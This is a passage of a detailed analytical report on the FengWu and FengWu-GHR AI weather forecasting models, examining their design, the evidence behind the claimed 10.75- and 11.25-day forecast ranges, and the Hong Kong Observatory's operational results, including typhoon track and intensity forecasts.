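Weather services run a slightly different version of FengWu from the one behind the launch claim of 10.75 days. FengWu's developers trained the original research version on ERA5, with 37 pressure levels. For real-time use they cut the levels to 13, which reduced the number of variables the model needed from a weather centre's operational analysis.

The laboratory has released two files for the 13-level model. v1 is trained on ERA5 alone and, according to the instructions, should be used only for tests on ERA5. The developers trained v2 further on operational analyses up to 2021 and recommend it for real-time data. Outside researchers can therefore use v2 to test something close to the deployed model. NVIDIA's *earth2studio.models.px.FengWu*, a guide to running the model, likewise describes the released model as an operational version that needs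 fewer variables than the one in the paper.

The extra training is necessary because ERA5 and the operational analysis differ systematically. ECMWF regularly upgrades the system behind the operational analysis, but not the one behind ERA5. A network trained only on ERA5 learns to predict ERA5's version of the weather, including its quirks. Han and colleagues call the difference a "domain gap" and say it worsens forecasts that start from an operational analysis.

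Removing levels could also make long-range forecasts worse. The top level in the 13-level model is 50 hPa, about 20 km up, whereas ERA5's 37 levels reach 1 hPa, at nearly 50 km. Disturbances in the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 km up, can affect the weather below for several weeks, and the deployed model has no direct information about the upper part of that layer. This may make little difference on most days, but it is another reason to test the deployed model before assuming that the research version's 10.75-day figure applies to it.

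Lai dates the Hong Kong Observatory's real-time runs of FengWu to mid-2023, only a few months after the launch.

### How FengWu-GHR reaches a 9 km grid

The 11.25-day figure probably refers to FengWu-GHR, the 9 km version. The Star's *Chinese AI improves forecasts as Hong Kong braces for super typhoons* (2026) reports that this model extended the effective range by 12 hours, to 11.25 days. That implies a previous range of 10.75 days, the figure from FengWu's launch.

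FengWu-GHR has a finer grid than FengWu and a different network design. It predicts the same 69 values, but its base network, which Han and colleagues call the meta model, has no separate encoders. This network stacks all the variables together, cuts the map into patches, passes the patches through a transformer and converts the result back into maps. Most of its layers apply attention only within local windows, some square and others stretched west–east or north–south to reflect the shape of climate zones. The meta model also starts from one state instead of two.

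| | Research FengWu | Deployed FengWu | FengWu-GHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure levels | 37 | 13 | 13 |
| Values per grid point | 189 | 69 | 69 |
| Grid points | 721 × 1,440 | 721 × 1,440 | 2,001 × 4,000 |
| Encoders | one for each kind of variable | one for each kind of variable | one for all variables |
| Training data | ERA5 | ERA5, then operational analyses to 2021 | ERA5 for 1979–2021, then operational analyses for 2016–2021 |

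Han and colleagues had two reasons not to train a 9 km model from scratch. ECMWF's analyses on that grid begin only in 2016. At four maps a day, six years provide about 8,800 maps, compared with about 61,000 from 42 years of ERA5. Training would also have required a very large amount of computing. They note that training GraphCast on the 0.25° grid took 21 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI processors. Even if training time rose only in proportion to the number of grid points, the same job on the finer grid would take more than five months.

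They therefore trained the meta model on ERA5 at 0.25° first, and adapted it to the finer grid in three stages.

**Splitting the fine grid.** A patch of 8 × 8 points covers an area about 240 km across on the coarse grid, by the paper's estimate, but only about 80 km across on the fine one. The trained network would make errors on the smaller patch, because everything in it would appear three times too large. Han and colleagues avoid this by dividing the fine map into coarse ones. The fine grid can be treated as blocks of 3 × 3 points, with the points in each block labelled A to I. All the A points together form a coarse map of the whole globe, all the B points form another, shifted by a few kilometres, and so on. The network makes a forecast from each of the nine maps, and the program puts the points back in their original places.

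Splitting also saves computation. With 8 × 8 patches, a coarse map has about 16,200 patches, and full attention compares 262 million pairs. A fine map with nine times as many patches would need 21 billion pairs. Nine separate coarse maps need 2.4 billion, one ninth as many. (The real grids differ by a factor of 2.8 in each direction, so the paper's factor of three is a simplification.)

The method's weakness is that the nine forecasts are independent. Point A and point B may be neighbours on the same hillside, but the network handles them in different maps and cannot pass information between them. Han and colleagues found that splitting gave acceptable forecasts on the fine grid but did not make them more accurate.

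The next stage, transfer learning, connects the nine maps. At a few places in the network, Han and colleagues inserted modules that put all the patches back in their true positions, apply attention within small regions, and then separate the patches again so that the rest of the network can continue as before. They trained this enlarged network on the operational analyses for 2016 to 2021, which taught it small-scale weather and adapted it from ERA5 to the data that real-time forecasts start from. They added only a few modules because a network with too many free parameters could have memorised six years of weather instead of learning general rules. They report a substantial improvement from this stage.

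The original FengWu uses the same parameters at every forecast step. Han and colleagues argue that different lead times may need different behaviour. For example, a network that starts from an accurate analysis should preserve fine detail, while one that starts from a nine-day forecast may do better to rely on it less. Storing a full set of parameters for each step would be impractical, so they gave each step its own adjustment using low-rank adaptation, a method first developed for language models.

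A layer of the network multiplies its input $x$ by a large matrix of parameters $W^0$. For step $t$, the method leaves $W^0$ unchanged and adds a small correction:

$$h^t=\left(W^0+\beta\,B^tA^t\right)x,\qquad \beta=\frac{\alpha}{r}$$

Here $h^t$ is the layer's output. If $W^0$ has $D$ rows and $K$ columns, then $B^t$ has $D$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A^t$ has $r$ rows and $K$ columns. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $D$ or $K$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Training adjusts only $A^t$ and $B^t$. It starts with $B^t$ at zero, so the correction is zero at first and the network begins from exactly what it has already learned.

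If $D=K=1{,}000$ and $r=8$, for example, the full matrix has a million parameters and the correction has 16,000. The corrections for all 45 steps to day 11.25 would have 720,000 parameters in total, fewer than one more copy of the matrix.

This stage may extend the forecast range because it directly targets errors at long lead times. It may also smooth the forecasts. Han and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning may explain why FengWu-GHR's forecasts become less active as the lead time grows. Their published comparison covers 40 steps, so it doesn't show whether they used new corrections or reused an earlier one for the last five steps before day 11.25.

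### Finer resolution and accuracy

The fine grid has 2,001 × 4,000 = 8,004,000 points and the coarse one has 1,038,240, so FengWu-GHR has about 7.7 times as many. Each point represents an area 7.7 times smaller, and the points are 2.8 times closer together.

This ratio is probably the source of the sevenfold gain in accuracy claimed in the magazine article *weather no bother* (CUHK in Touch, 2025). Ten months earlier, 新民晚报 had cited Bai Lei of the Shanghai laboratory for the same factor, but as a comparison of the old and new grid cells.

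If a model puts a typhoon 200 km from its true position, a finer grid only shows the misplaced typhoon in more detail. Han and colleagues' own results give a better idea of the gain in accuracy, with FengWu-GHR's error for Z500 11.5% to 21.7% lower than that of IFS-HRES from day 5 to day 10. IFS-HRES has the same grid resolution, so the extra grid points cannot explain that lead.

The finer grid matters most near the ground, where coasts, valleys and mountains shape the weather. Hong Kong's land area of about 1,100 square kilometres would fill one or two cells of the 0.25° grid and about a dozen of the 0.09° grid. On the finer grid, a model can forecast different temperatures for a harbour and the hills above it, which would be nearly the same on the coarser grid.

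The highs and lows in Z500 are usually thousands of kilometres wide, and a 25 km grid already represents them very well. By day 11, most of the smaller features are unpredictable anyway. If FengWu-GHR does gain half a day of range for Z500, the larger network, the adjustments for each step, or a change in the test is a more likely reason than the additional grid points.

### Running cost and the starting analysis

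Bai and Zhang's figure of 30 seconds for a ten-day FengWu forecast on one graphics processor is credible. The review by Ling and colleagues estimates the network's complexity at 8 trillion operations, presumably for one run, so the 40 runs in a ten-day forecast would take 320 trillion. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre processor, can do about 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, so it would need at least 16 seconds for the whole forecast.

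Bai and Zhang say that a physics-based model needs more than 10,000 computer nodes for an hour, and that FengWu reduces the computing time by a factor of over 2,000. These figures are inconsistent, because 10,000 node-hours is 1.2 million times FengWu's 30 seconds on one processor, if a node and a processor count as equal. The ECMWF ensemble described earlier used 1,530 nodes for 82 minutes to make 51 forecasts, or about 41 node-hours for each 15-day forecast and 27 for ten days. The ten-day figure is roughly 3,300 times FengWu's, so the factor of 2,000 is reasonable and the 10,000 nodes look like an overstatement for a single forecast.

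FengWu-GHR needs more powerful hardware. According to the code page from Han and colleagues, the 0.25° base model requires a graphics processor with at least 20 GB of memory, and the 0.09° version requires more than 50 GB. A laptop with 16 GB can run the software, but very slowly. Because the grid is split into nine maps, each step also takes about nine times as much computation as in the base model, not counting the extra modules. The page lists only the meta model among the released files, so outside researchers cannot use them to check the full system's range.

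These figures exclude the work of producing the starting state. FengWu needs a value for every variable at every grid point, so it cannot work directly from satellite, balloon and ground-station readings. It takes the values from an analysis that a conventional weather centre has already made, and any error in that analysis passes into the first run. Bai and Zhang's slides show some forecasts that start from ECMWF's analysis and others that start from the analysis of the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. Making an analysis, a process called data assimilation, requires a short forecast from the centre's physics-based model. If ECMWF switched off its physics-based system, the current version of FengWu would lose its usual starting point.

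The dependence may not be permanent. The review by Ling and colleagues describes two attempts to build assimilation around FengWu. FengWu-Adas uses a second neural network to combine observations with a forecast. FengWu-4DVar adapts the method that weather centres already use, which searches for the starting state whose forecast best fits the observations over several hours. That search requires calculating how a small change at the start would alter the forecast later. Programmers of physics-based models have to write a lot of special code to do this, whereas neural network software can do it automatically.

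## What hindcasts of past years show

In hindcasts for 2022, FengWu-GHR clearly beat IFS-HRES, and its lead grew between day 5 and day 10. The published results stop at day 10, so they don't cover the full 11.25 days. The developers' later descriptions of the original FengWu give ranges in days but few details of the tests.

### The original FengWu

Bai and Zhang report that FengWu extended the range for Z500 from 8.5 to 10.75 days and reached 14 days for two-metre temperature. They don't give the test year in their slides, but it was probably 2018. The public version's training data end in 2017, and Ling and colleagues, in their review, compare FengWu, three other AI models and IFS-HRES on 2018 weather. They conclude that the AI models were significantly better than IFS-HRES for Z500 and for the temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up.

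If the year was 2018, FengWu's lead over IFS-HRES may be smaller than the slides show. FuXi's developers reported a skilful lead time of 9.25 days for IFS-HRES that year, which would leave FengWu 1.5 days ahead instead of 2.25. The two teams may have scored IFS-HRES against different reference data.

The 14-day range for two-metre temperature may be a minimum. FengWu's forecasts end at day 14, with the 56th map, so the range would be 14 days even if the score were still above 0.6 at that point. The end of the forecasts does not limit the 10.75-day range for Z500, because they continue for another 13 maps.

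Ling and colleagues tested forecasts started from the operational analysis, which is closer to a forecaster's situation than a test on ERA5. They didn't report a range in days, so their test can't confirm the 10.75-day figure.

### FengWu-GHR against IFS-HRES in 2022

The FengWu-GHR paper contains the most detailed test of any version. Han and colleagues ran the model through 2022 and scored its forecasts and those of IFS-HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, on the same 0.09° grid. They compared eight variables:

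- the heights of the 500 and 850 hPa surfaces
- the temperatures at those two levels
- two-metre temperature and sea-level pressure
- the two components of the wind at 10 metres

The comparison covered eight variables at 40 six-hour steps each, or 320 targets. FengWu-GHR did better on 292 of them (91.3%). Its root mean square error for geopotential at 500 hPa (Z500) was 11.5% to 21.7% lower from day 5 to day 10. For temperature at 850 hPa, its error on day 10 was 24% lower, at 2.86 °C instead of 3.76 °C.

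A forecast that is good at hour 234 will nearly always be good at hour 240 too, so the 320 targets amount to eight curves rather than 320 independent tests. Han and colleagues don't list the 28 targets on which IFS-HRES did at least as well, which could be the first three or four steps of every variable or most of the curve for a single variable.

The test also covers only eight of the 69 values that FengWu-GHR predicts at each grid point. The eight include no humidity and nothing above 500 hPa, where the jet stream blows. Han and colleagues say they used a subset because the IFS-HRES archive is so large, which is reasonable. The omission hardly affects the claim about forecast range, which probably rests on Z500, but the 91.3% applies only to those eight variables.

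### Strengths and weaknesses of the test

The best feature of the design is that FengWu-GHR and IFS-HRES both started from ECMWF's operational analysis. Both were also scored against it, so any difference in their scores came from the forecasts themselves.

Han and colleagues also chose a recent year because ECMWF keeps improving IFS-HRES, which made 2022 a harder test than 2018. The IFS-HRES forecasts for 2022 came from an older version than the 2023 one the paper describes as current.

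A shared reference can still favour the AI model slightly. FengWu-GHR learned from six years of ECMWF analyses, including any systematic errors in them. If the analysis is always half a degree too warm over some desert, a network trained on it will learn the same error and score better for it. Weather station observations provide a check, because the thermometers don't share the analysis's errors.

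Using a single test year matters more for the measured range of skilful forecasts than for the comparison between the two models. A year that was easy to forecast would have lengthened both ranges, perhaps by a quarter or half a day, but both models were tested on the same weather.

The six-year climatology has a similar effect, though a recent climatology contains less drift from global warming than an average over several decades. The root mean square error doesn't involve climatology, so the reductions of 11.5% to 21.7% are more reliable than any skilful range calculated from the same forecasts.

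The developers designed the model, chose the test and scored the results themselves, and outside researchers cannot repeat the test with the released files. Machine-learning researchers usually train on one part of their data, choose between designs using a second, and keep a third for a final test that they look at only once. Han and colleagues mention no separate data for choosing between designs. If they compared several designs on 2022 and kept the best, the published scores would be somewhat too good. This effect is usually small compared with a 20% reduction in error, but it could matter for a gain of one or two six-hour steps.

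### How much smoothing could explain

The fall in FengWu-GHR's activity at long lead times raises the possibility that the model reduced its errors by drawing weaker highs and lows.

How far the activity fell is uncertain. The paper's text defines activity in the usual way, as the standard deviation of the anomalies, but the printed formula subtracts the forecast from the analysis, so it measures how much the errors vary. The formula could be a misprint, since it also lacks a square, but the chart seems to match it. The scale for Z500 activity is labelled from 200 to 800 m²/s², almost the same as the scale for Z500 error. Real Z500 anomalies are about 900 m²/s² in the northern mid-latitudes, and a physics-based model such as IFS-HRES keeps them near their natural size throughout the forecast, so its true activity would be an almost flat line near the top of the chart. If the chart shows the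 variation of the errors instead, FengWu-GHR's lower curve only repeats the finding that its errors are smaller.

The formulas from the section on forecast ranges set a limit on what smoothing could achieve. Shrinking realistic anomalies by the ideal amount reduces the squared error, relative to climatology, from $2(1-\mathrm{ACC})$ to $1-\mathrm{ACC}^2$. The RMSE therefore falls at most to

$$\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{smoothed}}}{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{realistic}}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+\mathrm{ACC}}{2}}$$

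of its former value if the pattern stays the same.

On day 5, IFS-HRES has an ACC of about 0.9 for Z500. Shrinking its anomalies would lower its error by 2.5%, while FengWu's lead is 11.5%. On day 10, when the ACC is 0.50 to 0.55, shrinking could lower the error by 12% or 13%, while the paper reports a lead of 21.7%. Shrinking can therefore explain at most a little over half of FengWu's lead on day 10 and much less on day 5. The rest must come from a higher correlation with the real weather, though part of that could result from leaving out small, unpredictable features.

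In *Comparative evaluation of data-driven weather forecast models performance for medium- to extended-range*, Ho, Leung and colleagues (2026), none of whom co-wrote the FengWu-GHR paper, examined forecasts for 2024. They found that FengWu-GHR produced more realistic highs, lows and fronts in the medium range than lower-resolution versions did. This suggests that its maps are less blurred than those of the 25 km model, though they may still be smoother than the real weather.

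### Thermometers at 18,150 stations

Han and colleagues also compared forecasts from FengWu-GHR, IFS-HRES and Pangu-Weather with temperature readings from 18,150 weather stations around the world, collected by the US National Centers for Environmental Information. The comparison covered July to December 2022, at midnight and noon UTC. FengWu-GHR had the smallest error in all six months and at every lead time from day 2 to day 10. The table gives the RMSE in °C for July and December.

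| Month and model | Day 2 | Day 5 | Day 8 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, IFS-HRES | 2.50 | 2.82 | 3.41 | 3.80 |
| July, Pangu-Weather | 2.44 | 2.83 | 3.42 | 3.75 |
| July, FengWu-GHR | 2.40 | 2.67 | 3.12 | 3.30 |
| December, IFS-HRES | 2.78 | 3.38 | 4.57 | 5.35 |
| December, Pangu-Weather | 2.60 | 3.31 | 4.45 | 5.20 |
| December, FengWu-GHR | 2.59 | 3.10 | 3.95 | 4.46 |

In both months, FengWu-GHR's error on day 10 was about the same as IFS-HRES's error between day 7 and day 8. This gain of more than two days is close to the one Bai and Zhang give for the original FengWu's Z500 forecasts. Some of the gain may come from smoothing, since the test used RMSE. But the readings are independent of ECMWF's analysis, so FengWu-GHR's lead in 2022 did not come only from imitating the data it was scored against.

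Han and colleagues' results from this test give little support to their conclusion that a finer grid suits station forecasts better. On day 2, FengWu-GHR was only 0.01 to 0.04 °C better than Pangu-Weather, whose grid is almost three times as coarse. IFS-HRES has the same 9 km grid as FengWu-GHR and did worst of the three. If FengWu-GHR led because its finer grid shows hills and coastlines in more detail, the lead should have been visible from the start. Instead it appeared mainly after day 5, and reached 0.74 °C over Pangu-Weather by day 10 in December. That timing fits better with something that affects long forecasts, such as the separate adjustments for each step or a smoother map.

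Even two days ahead, the typical error was about 2.5 °C. Much of it probably arises because a grid point represents the average of about 80 square kilometres, while a station measures a single spot, which may be in a valley, on a roof or beside an airport runway. Weather services usually correct for such differences with statistics from each station's past. Such a correction would probably reduce the errors of all three models and could change the gaps between them.

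The dataset covers all of 2022 and includes wind speed, but the published results are for temperature in the second half of the year. These results also represent land much better than sea. Z500 is scored over the whole globe, so the station test can support the general claim that FengWu-GHR makes better forecasts at long lead times, but it does not confirm a range for Z500.

### A heat wave and a winter storm

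The paper's two case studies cover extreme events in 2022, and FengWu-GHR did well in both. In the first, Han and colleagues started all three models at noon UTC on 7 July and compared their temperature maps around Chongqing for two, four and six days later. That summer the city had more than twenty consecutive days above 40 °C. Both AI models predicted the strength of the heat, while IFS-HRES did not. FengWu-GHR also showed more accurately where the heat was centred and how it moved.

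Noon UTC is eight in the evening in Chongqing, so the maps show the heat after the afternoon peak. The paper compares them only visually and gives no error figures for the region. Pangu-Weather couldn't have matched the fine detail of the analysis, because its grid points are about 25 km apart. Heat waves tend to persist, so a simple forecast that repeated the temperatures of 7 July might have done fairly well, but the paper doesn't include one.

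The second case is the North American storm of 21 to 26 December, which killed at least 106 people. Han and colleagues followed the forecasts for one weather station in New York from 1 November to 31 December, always at noon UTC, which is early morning there. All three models predicted the sudden fall in temperature on 23 and 24 December up to three days ahead. According to the paper, FengWu-GHR predicted the minimum temperature accurately nine days ahead.

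The average errors over the two months, in °C, put this success in context:

| Lead time | Pangu-Weather | IFS-HRES | FengWu-GHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.46 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 3 days | 1.47 | 2.05 | 1.29 |
| 5 days | 2.12 | 2.65 | 2.11 |
| 7 days | 3.73 | 3.94 | 3.06 |
| 9 days | 5.04 | 5.79 | 4.61 |

FengWu-GHR was the best of the three, though it tied with Pangu-Weather on day 5. At nine days its typical error was still 4.6 °C. If errors follow a bell curve, about a third of its nine-day forecasts would be within 2 °C of the actual temperature, compared with a little over a quarter for IFS-HRES. An accurate nine-day forecast for a single morning is therefore only weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

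The paper also overgeneralises part of this result. Han and colleagues write that FengWu-GHR reduced the "global mean temperature trajectory error" one week ahead by 18.0% compared with Pangu-Weather and 22.3% compared with IFS-HRES. Those percentages exactly match the seven-day errors in the table, so they apply to 61 mornings at one station in New York.

Case studies are still useful for finding out what a model can do. Smooth forecasts often miss extremes, and the New York case suggests that FengWu-GHR can sometimes predict a severe cold spell nine days ahead. But researchers choose such cases after the event, when they know which forecasts succeeded. To judge whether a forecaster could have relied on the warning, they would also need to count the severe cold spells the model predicted that never came. The average errors for New York include any false alarms in those two months, so they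 are better evidence than the forecast of the storm.

### The search for a test behind 11.25 days

No test in the FengWu-GHR paper produces a range of 11.25 days. The comparison with IFS-HRES and the station test end at day 10, and the New York forecasts end at day 9. Han and colleagues describe the model as preliminary and don't give an effective range for it.

Ling and colleagues cite the same paper for their figure of 11 days, although the figure isn't in it. Bai Lei helped write both the paper and their review, so the review may draw on the team's unpublished results. Bai and Zhang's later slides repeat the station test and the heat wave for FengWu-GHR and give a range only for the original model.

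The HK PEI Lab page, the CUHK article and The Standard's headline, *CUHK's AI weather forecasting system FengWu achieves 11.25 day accuracy*, all give 11.25 days without identifying a published test. The developers may have described a test in launch material or kept it internal. For comparison, 赵 reports that the announcement of CMA's Fengqing system specified the variable, the test period and the type of forecast, and stated that the test data were independent.

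The paper may stop at day 10 simply because IFS-HRES forecasts ended there in 2022, so Han and colleagues had no later ones to compare with FengWu-GHR's. It would still have been easy to run FengWu-GHR for five more steps and score the results, and the developers probably did so.

We can roughly check the 11.25-day figure against the published errors if we assume that the 21.7% reduction in Z500 error applies to day 10, that IFS-HRES had realistic activity and an ACC of 0.50 to 0.55 on that day, and that FengWu-GHR's ACC then fell by 0.02 per step. If the ACC of IFS-HRES was 0.50, its squared error equals that of climatology, and FengWu-GHR's is $0.783^2$, or 61% of it. FengWu-GHR would need an ACC of 0.69 to reach that error if it also had realistic activity, but only 0.62 if it shrank its anomalies by the amount that minimizes squared error. The table gives the results for IFS-HRES ACCs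 of 0.50 and 0.55.

| ACC of IFS-HRES on day 10 | FengWu-GHR's activity | ACC of FengWu-GHR on day 10 | Estimated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | ideally reduced | 0.62 | 10.25 days |
| 0.50 | realistic | 0.69 | 11 days |
| 0.55 | ideally reduced | 0.67 | 10.75 days |
| 0.55 | realistic | 0.72 | 11.5 days |

All four estimates are above 10 days, so the 2022 hindcast supports the claim that FengWu-GHR's range for Z500 exceeded 10 days in a test of past weather. A range of 11.25 days is plausible, but the results fit 10.5 days equally well. The estimates assume a climatology from several decades, and using the paper's six-year climatology instead could raise a range of 10.75 or 11 days to 11.25.

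## What the weather services that use it have found

The Hong Kong Observatory has run FengWu in real time since mid-2023. Its staff judge that AI models as a group forecast large-scale weather patterns over the next ten days as well as conventional models, or slightly better. FengWu has predicted typhoon tracks well, but the winds it predicts for typhoons have been much too weak. Most of the published figures cover ten days or less, so they are only indirect evidence for or against the 11.25-day claim.

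### FengWu in Hong Kong's daily forecasts

The Observatory runs several global AI models side by side. The *Activity Report 2025* (2025) of the Typhoon Committee, an intergovernmental body of Asian and Pacific weather services, lists FengWu, Aurora, Fengqing, FuXi, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. All of them start from ECMWF's operational analysis. Lai also lists AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model.

The first runs must have used the 25 km FengWu, because the developers didn't present FengWu-GHR until early 2024. Lai's article cites the FengWu-GHR paper for "Fengwu", so the Observatory may have later switched to the 9 km version or added it. The Observatory didn't specify the version in its published typhoon results.

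At first, forecasters used the AI models as an extra reference. In 2025 the Observatory began using them operationally for typhoons, combining their forecast tracks with those of conventional models. In other daily work, software corrects each model's known biases and forecasters then compare the results. According to Lai, they weigh a model's past performance, its stability from run to run and its agreement with the latest observations, then adjust the forecast for local terrain and climate.

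The Observatory publishes some of this output on its Earth Weather website. Ho Chun-kit's *Extension of Computer Model Forecasts to 15 Days* describes how it extended the range of the site's model charts in October 2023 and added Pangu-Weather. The Observatory added FengWu's charts later. Its own public forecast stops at nine days, which is consistent with the 11.25-day figure because that figure describes global patterns, not the weather in one city.

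Super Typhoon Ragasa, in September 2025, showed how uncertain forecasts for the later days can be. *How to Interpret Computer Model Weather Forecasts?* (Leung and Ho, 2025) reports that about nine days before landfall, FengWu, AIFS and ECMWF's conventional model all predicted an intense storm, while other models kept it relatively weak. The predicted tracks also differed, some passing just south of Hong Kong and others heading for eastern Guangdong. The Hong Kong Observatory later issued its highest storm signal for Ragasa. FengWu was right about the danger, but nobody could have known at the time which models to believe. Leung and Ho advise the public not to rely on a single model for forecasts beyond a few days.

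The Observatory has also tested whether AI models improve its automatic temperature forecasts. The existing system corrects several conventional models with local observations and averages them, giving more weight to those with better records. Chow (2025), in *Location-specific Automatic Weather Forecast using AI Weather Model*, reports what happened when the Observatory did the same with FengWu, FuXi, Pangu-Weather and AIFS for April to July 2025:

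| Temperature at the Observatory | Lead time | Error of the four AI models, compared with the existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Daily minimum | up to 9 days | 3% to 16% lower |
| Daily maximum | days 2 to 5 | about 10% lower |
| Daily maximum | days 8 and 9 | about 10% higher |

The AI models did worse on days 8 and 9, although long lead times are supposed to be their strength. One reason may be that an average of several corrected models is harder to beat than IFS-HRES alone. Afternoon temperatures in spring and summer also depend on cloud and rain, which FengWu doesn't predict. Combining both kinds of model gave the best results, reducing the error in the daily minimum by about 10% on average over the nine days. The test covered only four months at one site, and because it pooled four AI models, FengWu's contribution can't be isolated.

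### Large-scale patterns, live and in hindcasts

The Observatory's verification of its models in 2024 is the result from live forecasts closest to the 11.25-day claim. Lai reports that the AI models forecast large-scale patterns over the next ten days about as well as conventional models, or slightly better. This is a smaller lead than FengWu-GHR had in the 2022 hindcast, where its Z500 error on day 10 was 21.7% below that of IFS-HRES.

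The two results may be compatible. Lai's summary covers several AI models, some perhaps weaker than FengWu. The Observatory may also have scored a region around East Asia instead of the whole globe, and ECMWF had upgraded IFS-HRES since 2022. But "slightly" would be an odd description if every AI model had gained two days over conventional forecasts in live use.

Live forecasts can't be adjusted after the event, and they reveal practical problems such as late data or a forecast that changes sharply from one run to the next. Hindcasts are better for measuring small differences between models, because developers can run two models on every day of a year and score both over the whole globe. A weather service's live record may cover only a few months or a few storms, and the service may replace a model partway through. A year of hindcasts is therefore a better test of a half-day gain in effective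 range than a typhoon season of live forecasts, provided the developers haven't tuned the model on that year.

### Typhoon tracks

An early record of FengWu's live typhoon forecasts covers seven storms from September 2023 onwards: Saola, Haikui, Kirogi, Yun-yeung, Koinu, Bolaven and an unnamed storm. Bai and Zhang's slides compare FengWu with four conventional global models at lead times of up to five days. They use two sets of FengWu forecasts, one started from ECMWF's analysis and the other from the American one. The slides give the storms' names in traditional Chinese characters, which are standard in Hong Kong but not in Shanghai, so the Observatory may have done the scoring. With only seven storms, one erratic typhoon can dominate the averages.

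The Typhoon Committee's evaluation of the 2024 season is larger and more independent. Five weather services submitted 19 sets of AI forecasts for the western North Pacific. The Korea Meteorological Administration, which didn't run FengWu, scored them against the storm positions recorded by Japan's typhoon centre. The table shows the Observatory's four models. Track error is the distance between the storm's forecast and actual centres, and a negative wind error means the forecast storm was too weak.

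| Model | Track error, day 1 (km) | Day 3 | Day 5 | Wind error, day 1 (knots) | Day 3 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FengWu | 52 | 130 | 343 | −23.7 | −30.0 | −34.2 |
| FuXi | 54 | 121 | 293 | −23.5 | −27.7 | −26.9 |
| GraphCast | 49 | 127 | 370 | −22.2 | −27.8 | −26.4 |
| Pangu-Weather | 54 | 114 | 315 | −22.2 | −25.8 | −24.4 |
| Average of all AI forecasts | 64 | 159 | 417 | −23.3 | −29.1 | −28.5 |

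The Shanghai Meteorological Service also ran FengWu, and its error on day 5 was 315 km, compared with the Observatory's 343 km. The difference shows how much the result depends on the method for finding a storm's centre and on the choice of forecasts to score. FengWu's average error across both services was 330 km.

Much of FengWu's lead over the overall average comes from its starting data. The Korean service ran Pangu-Weather from three analyses, and the error on day 5 was 318 km with ECMWF's analysis, 460 km with the Unified Model's and 569 km with the one from Korea's own model. Both sets of FengWu forecasts started from ECMWF's analysis. The ten sets of AI forecasts that started from that analysis had an average error of 353 km on day 5, and FengWu was only about 6% better than that average.

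The AI models also had smaller track errors than two conventional models and the official forecasts of five agencies, and the gap widened at longer lead times. This comparison slightly favours the AI models, because the evaluators picked the best one from each contributor after seeing the scores. In a radio interview on 8 August 2025, which Lam reported in The Standard, the Observatory's He Yuheng put the average five-day track error at 300 to 500 km for AI models and 500 to 800 km for conventional models. Even an error of 300 km could be the difference between a typhoon hitting Hong Kong and missing it.

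Conventional models remain useful even where their errors are larger, because they make different mistakes. Suppose two forecasts have errors of the same typical size $e$, and the correlation between the errors is $\rho$. The error of their average is then

$$e\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

Averaging reduces an error of $e$ = 330 km only to 322 km if $\rho$ = 0.9, but to 286 km if $\rho$ = 0.5. FengWu, FuXi and Pangu-Weather were all trained on ERA5, and in Hong Kong they start from the same analysis, so their errors are probably quite similar. Adding a physics-based model can therefore reduce the error more than adding another AI model. In tests of other AI models on typhoons from 2021 to 2024, the Japan Meteorological Agency found that combining them with conventional models worked better than combining the AI models alone.

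Choy and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2025 season, the Observatory's first year of operational typhoon forecasting with AI. The AI models again had smaller track errors than the selected conventional models. They also settled on the actual track earlier and changed less from one run to the next. Steady forecasts make it easier to advise schools, ports and airlines, though they can still be wrong. Choy and colleagues caution that their results cover one season, some of the region's storms and a selection of AI models.

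### Storms that were too weak

Bai and Zhang's slides describe FengWu's forecasts of the 2023 storms as "persistently too weak", like those of other AI models. In the 2024 results, FengWu's five-day forecasts underestimated the maximum wind by an average of 34 knots (63 km/h). With an error of that size, a typhoon with 90-knot winds would be forecast at 56 knots, below the 64-knot threshold for a typhoon.

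A coarse grid is part of the reason. The strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye, and a grid with points 25 km apart spreads them over too wide an area. Training the model for the smallest average error also makes it forecast a weaker storm when the storm's position is uncertain, as explained earlier.

FengWu's wind error grew faster with lead time than that of the Observatory's other models. Between day 1 and day 5 it increased by 10.5 knots, compared with 2.2 for Pangu-Weather, 3.4 for FuXi and 4.2 for GraphCast. On day 5 it was the largest of the 17 sets of forecasts with enough wind data to score, though the difference from the average was not statistically significant. Increasing smoothness could explain this growth, but the grid can't, because it is the same on day 5 as on day 1. Smoothing also tends to lengthen the effective range, so the typhoon record is a reason to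 check how smooth FengWu's maps are by day 11.

The Observatory reduces the problem by feeding the large-scale forecast from an AI model into a finer regional model that solves physical equations. According to the Typhoon Committee, this combination captured the rapid strengthening of Super Typhoon Yagi in 2024. Another team tested a similar combination, with FuXi as the global model, on all of that year's western Pacific typhoons. *Machine Learning (ML)–Physics Fusion Model Outperforms Both Physics-Only and ML-Only Models* (2025) reports intensity errors 59.7% smaller than FuXi's at three days and 47.6% smaller at five.

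CMA corrects the winds with a second neural network, which estimates the storm's true strength from the weather around it. This cuts the average intensity error of its global AI forecasts by 40%. CMA's National Meteorological Center runs FengWu from ECMWF's analysis, together with Pangu-Weather, FuXi, GraphCast and FourCastNet, as a reference for its forecasters. It also runs Fengqing, which it developed with Tsinghua University.

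How much AI models underestimate storm intensity depends on the model and the year. Yang, Chen and Nie (2026) evaluated forecasts for the 27 named storms of the 2025 season and found that six AI models still underestimated intensity at every lead time, though by less than in 2024, and that conventional models remained better.

Google DeepMind trained WeatherNext Cyclones on a worldwide database of past cyclones as well as on global analyses, so it could learn from recorded wind speeds that a coarse grid smooths out. Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts* quotes the developers' results for storms from 2023 to 2025, which show an average lead-time gain of a day or more over leading operational models in forecasts of track, intensity and size. According to The Star, the US National Hurricane Center worked with DeepMind on an AI hurricane model and used it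 experimentally in 2025.

### New storms and the 9 km version

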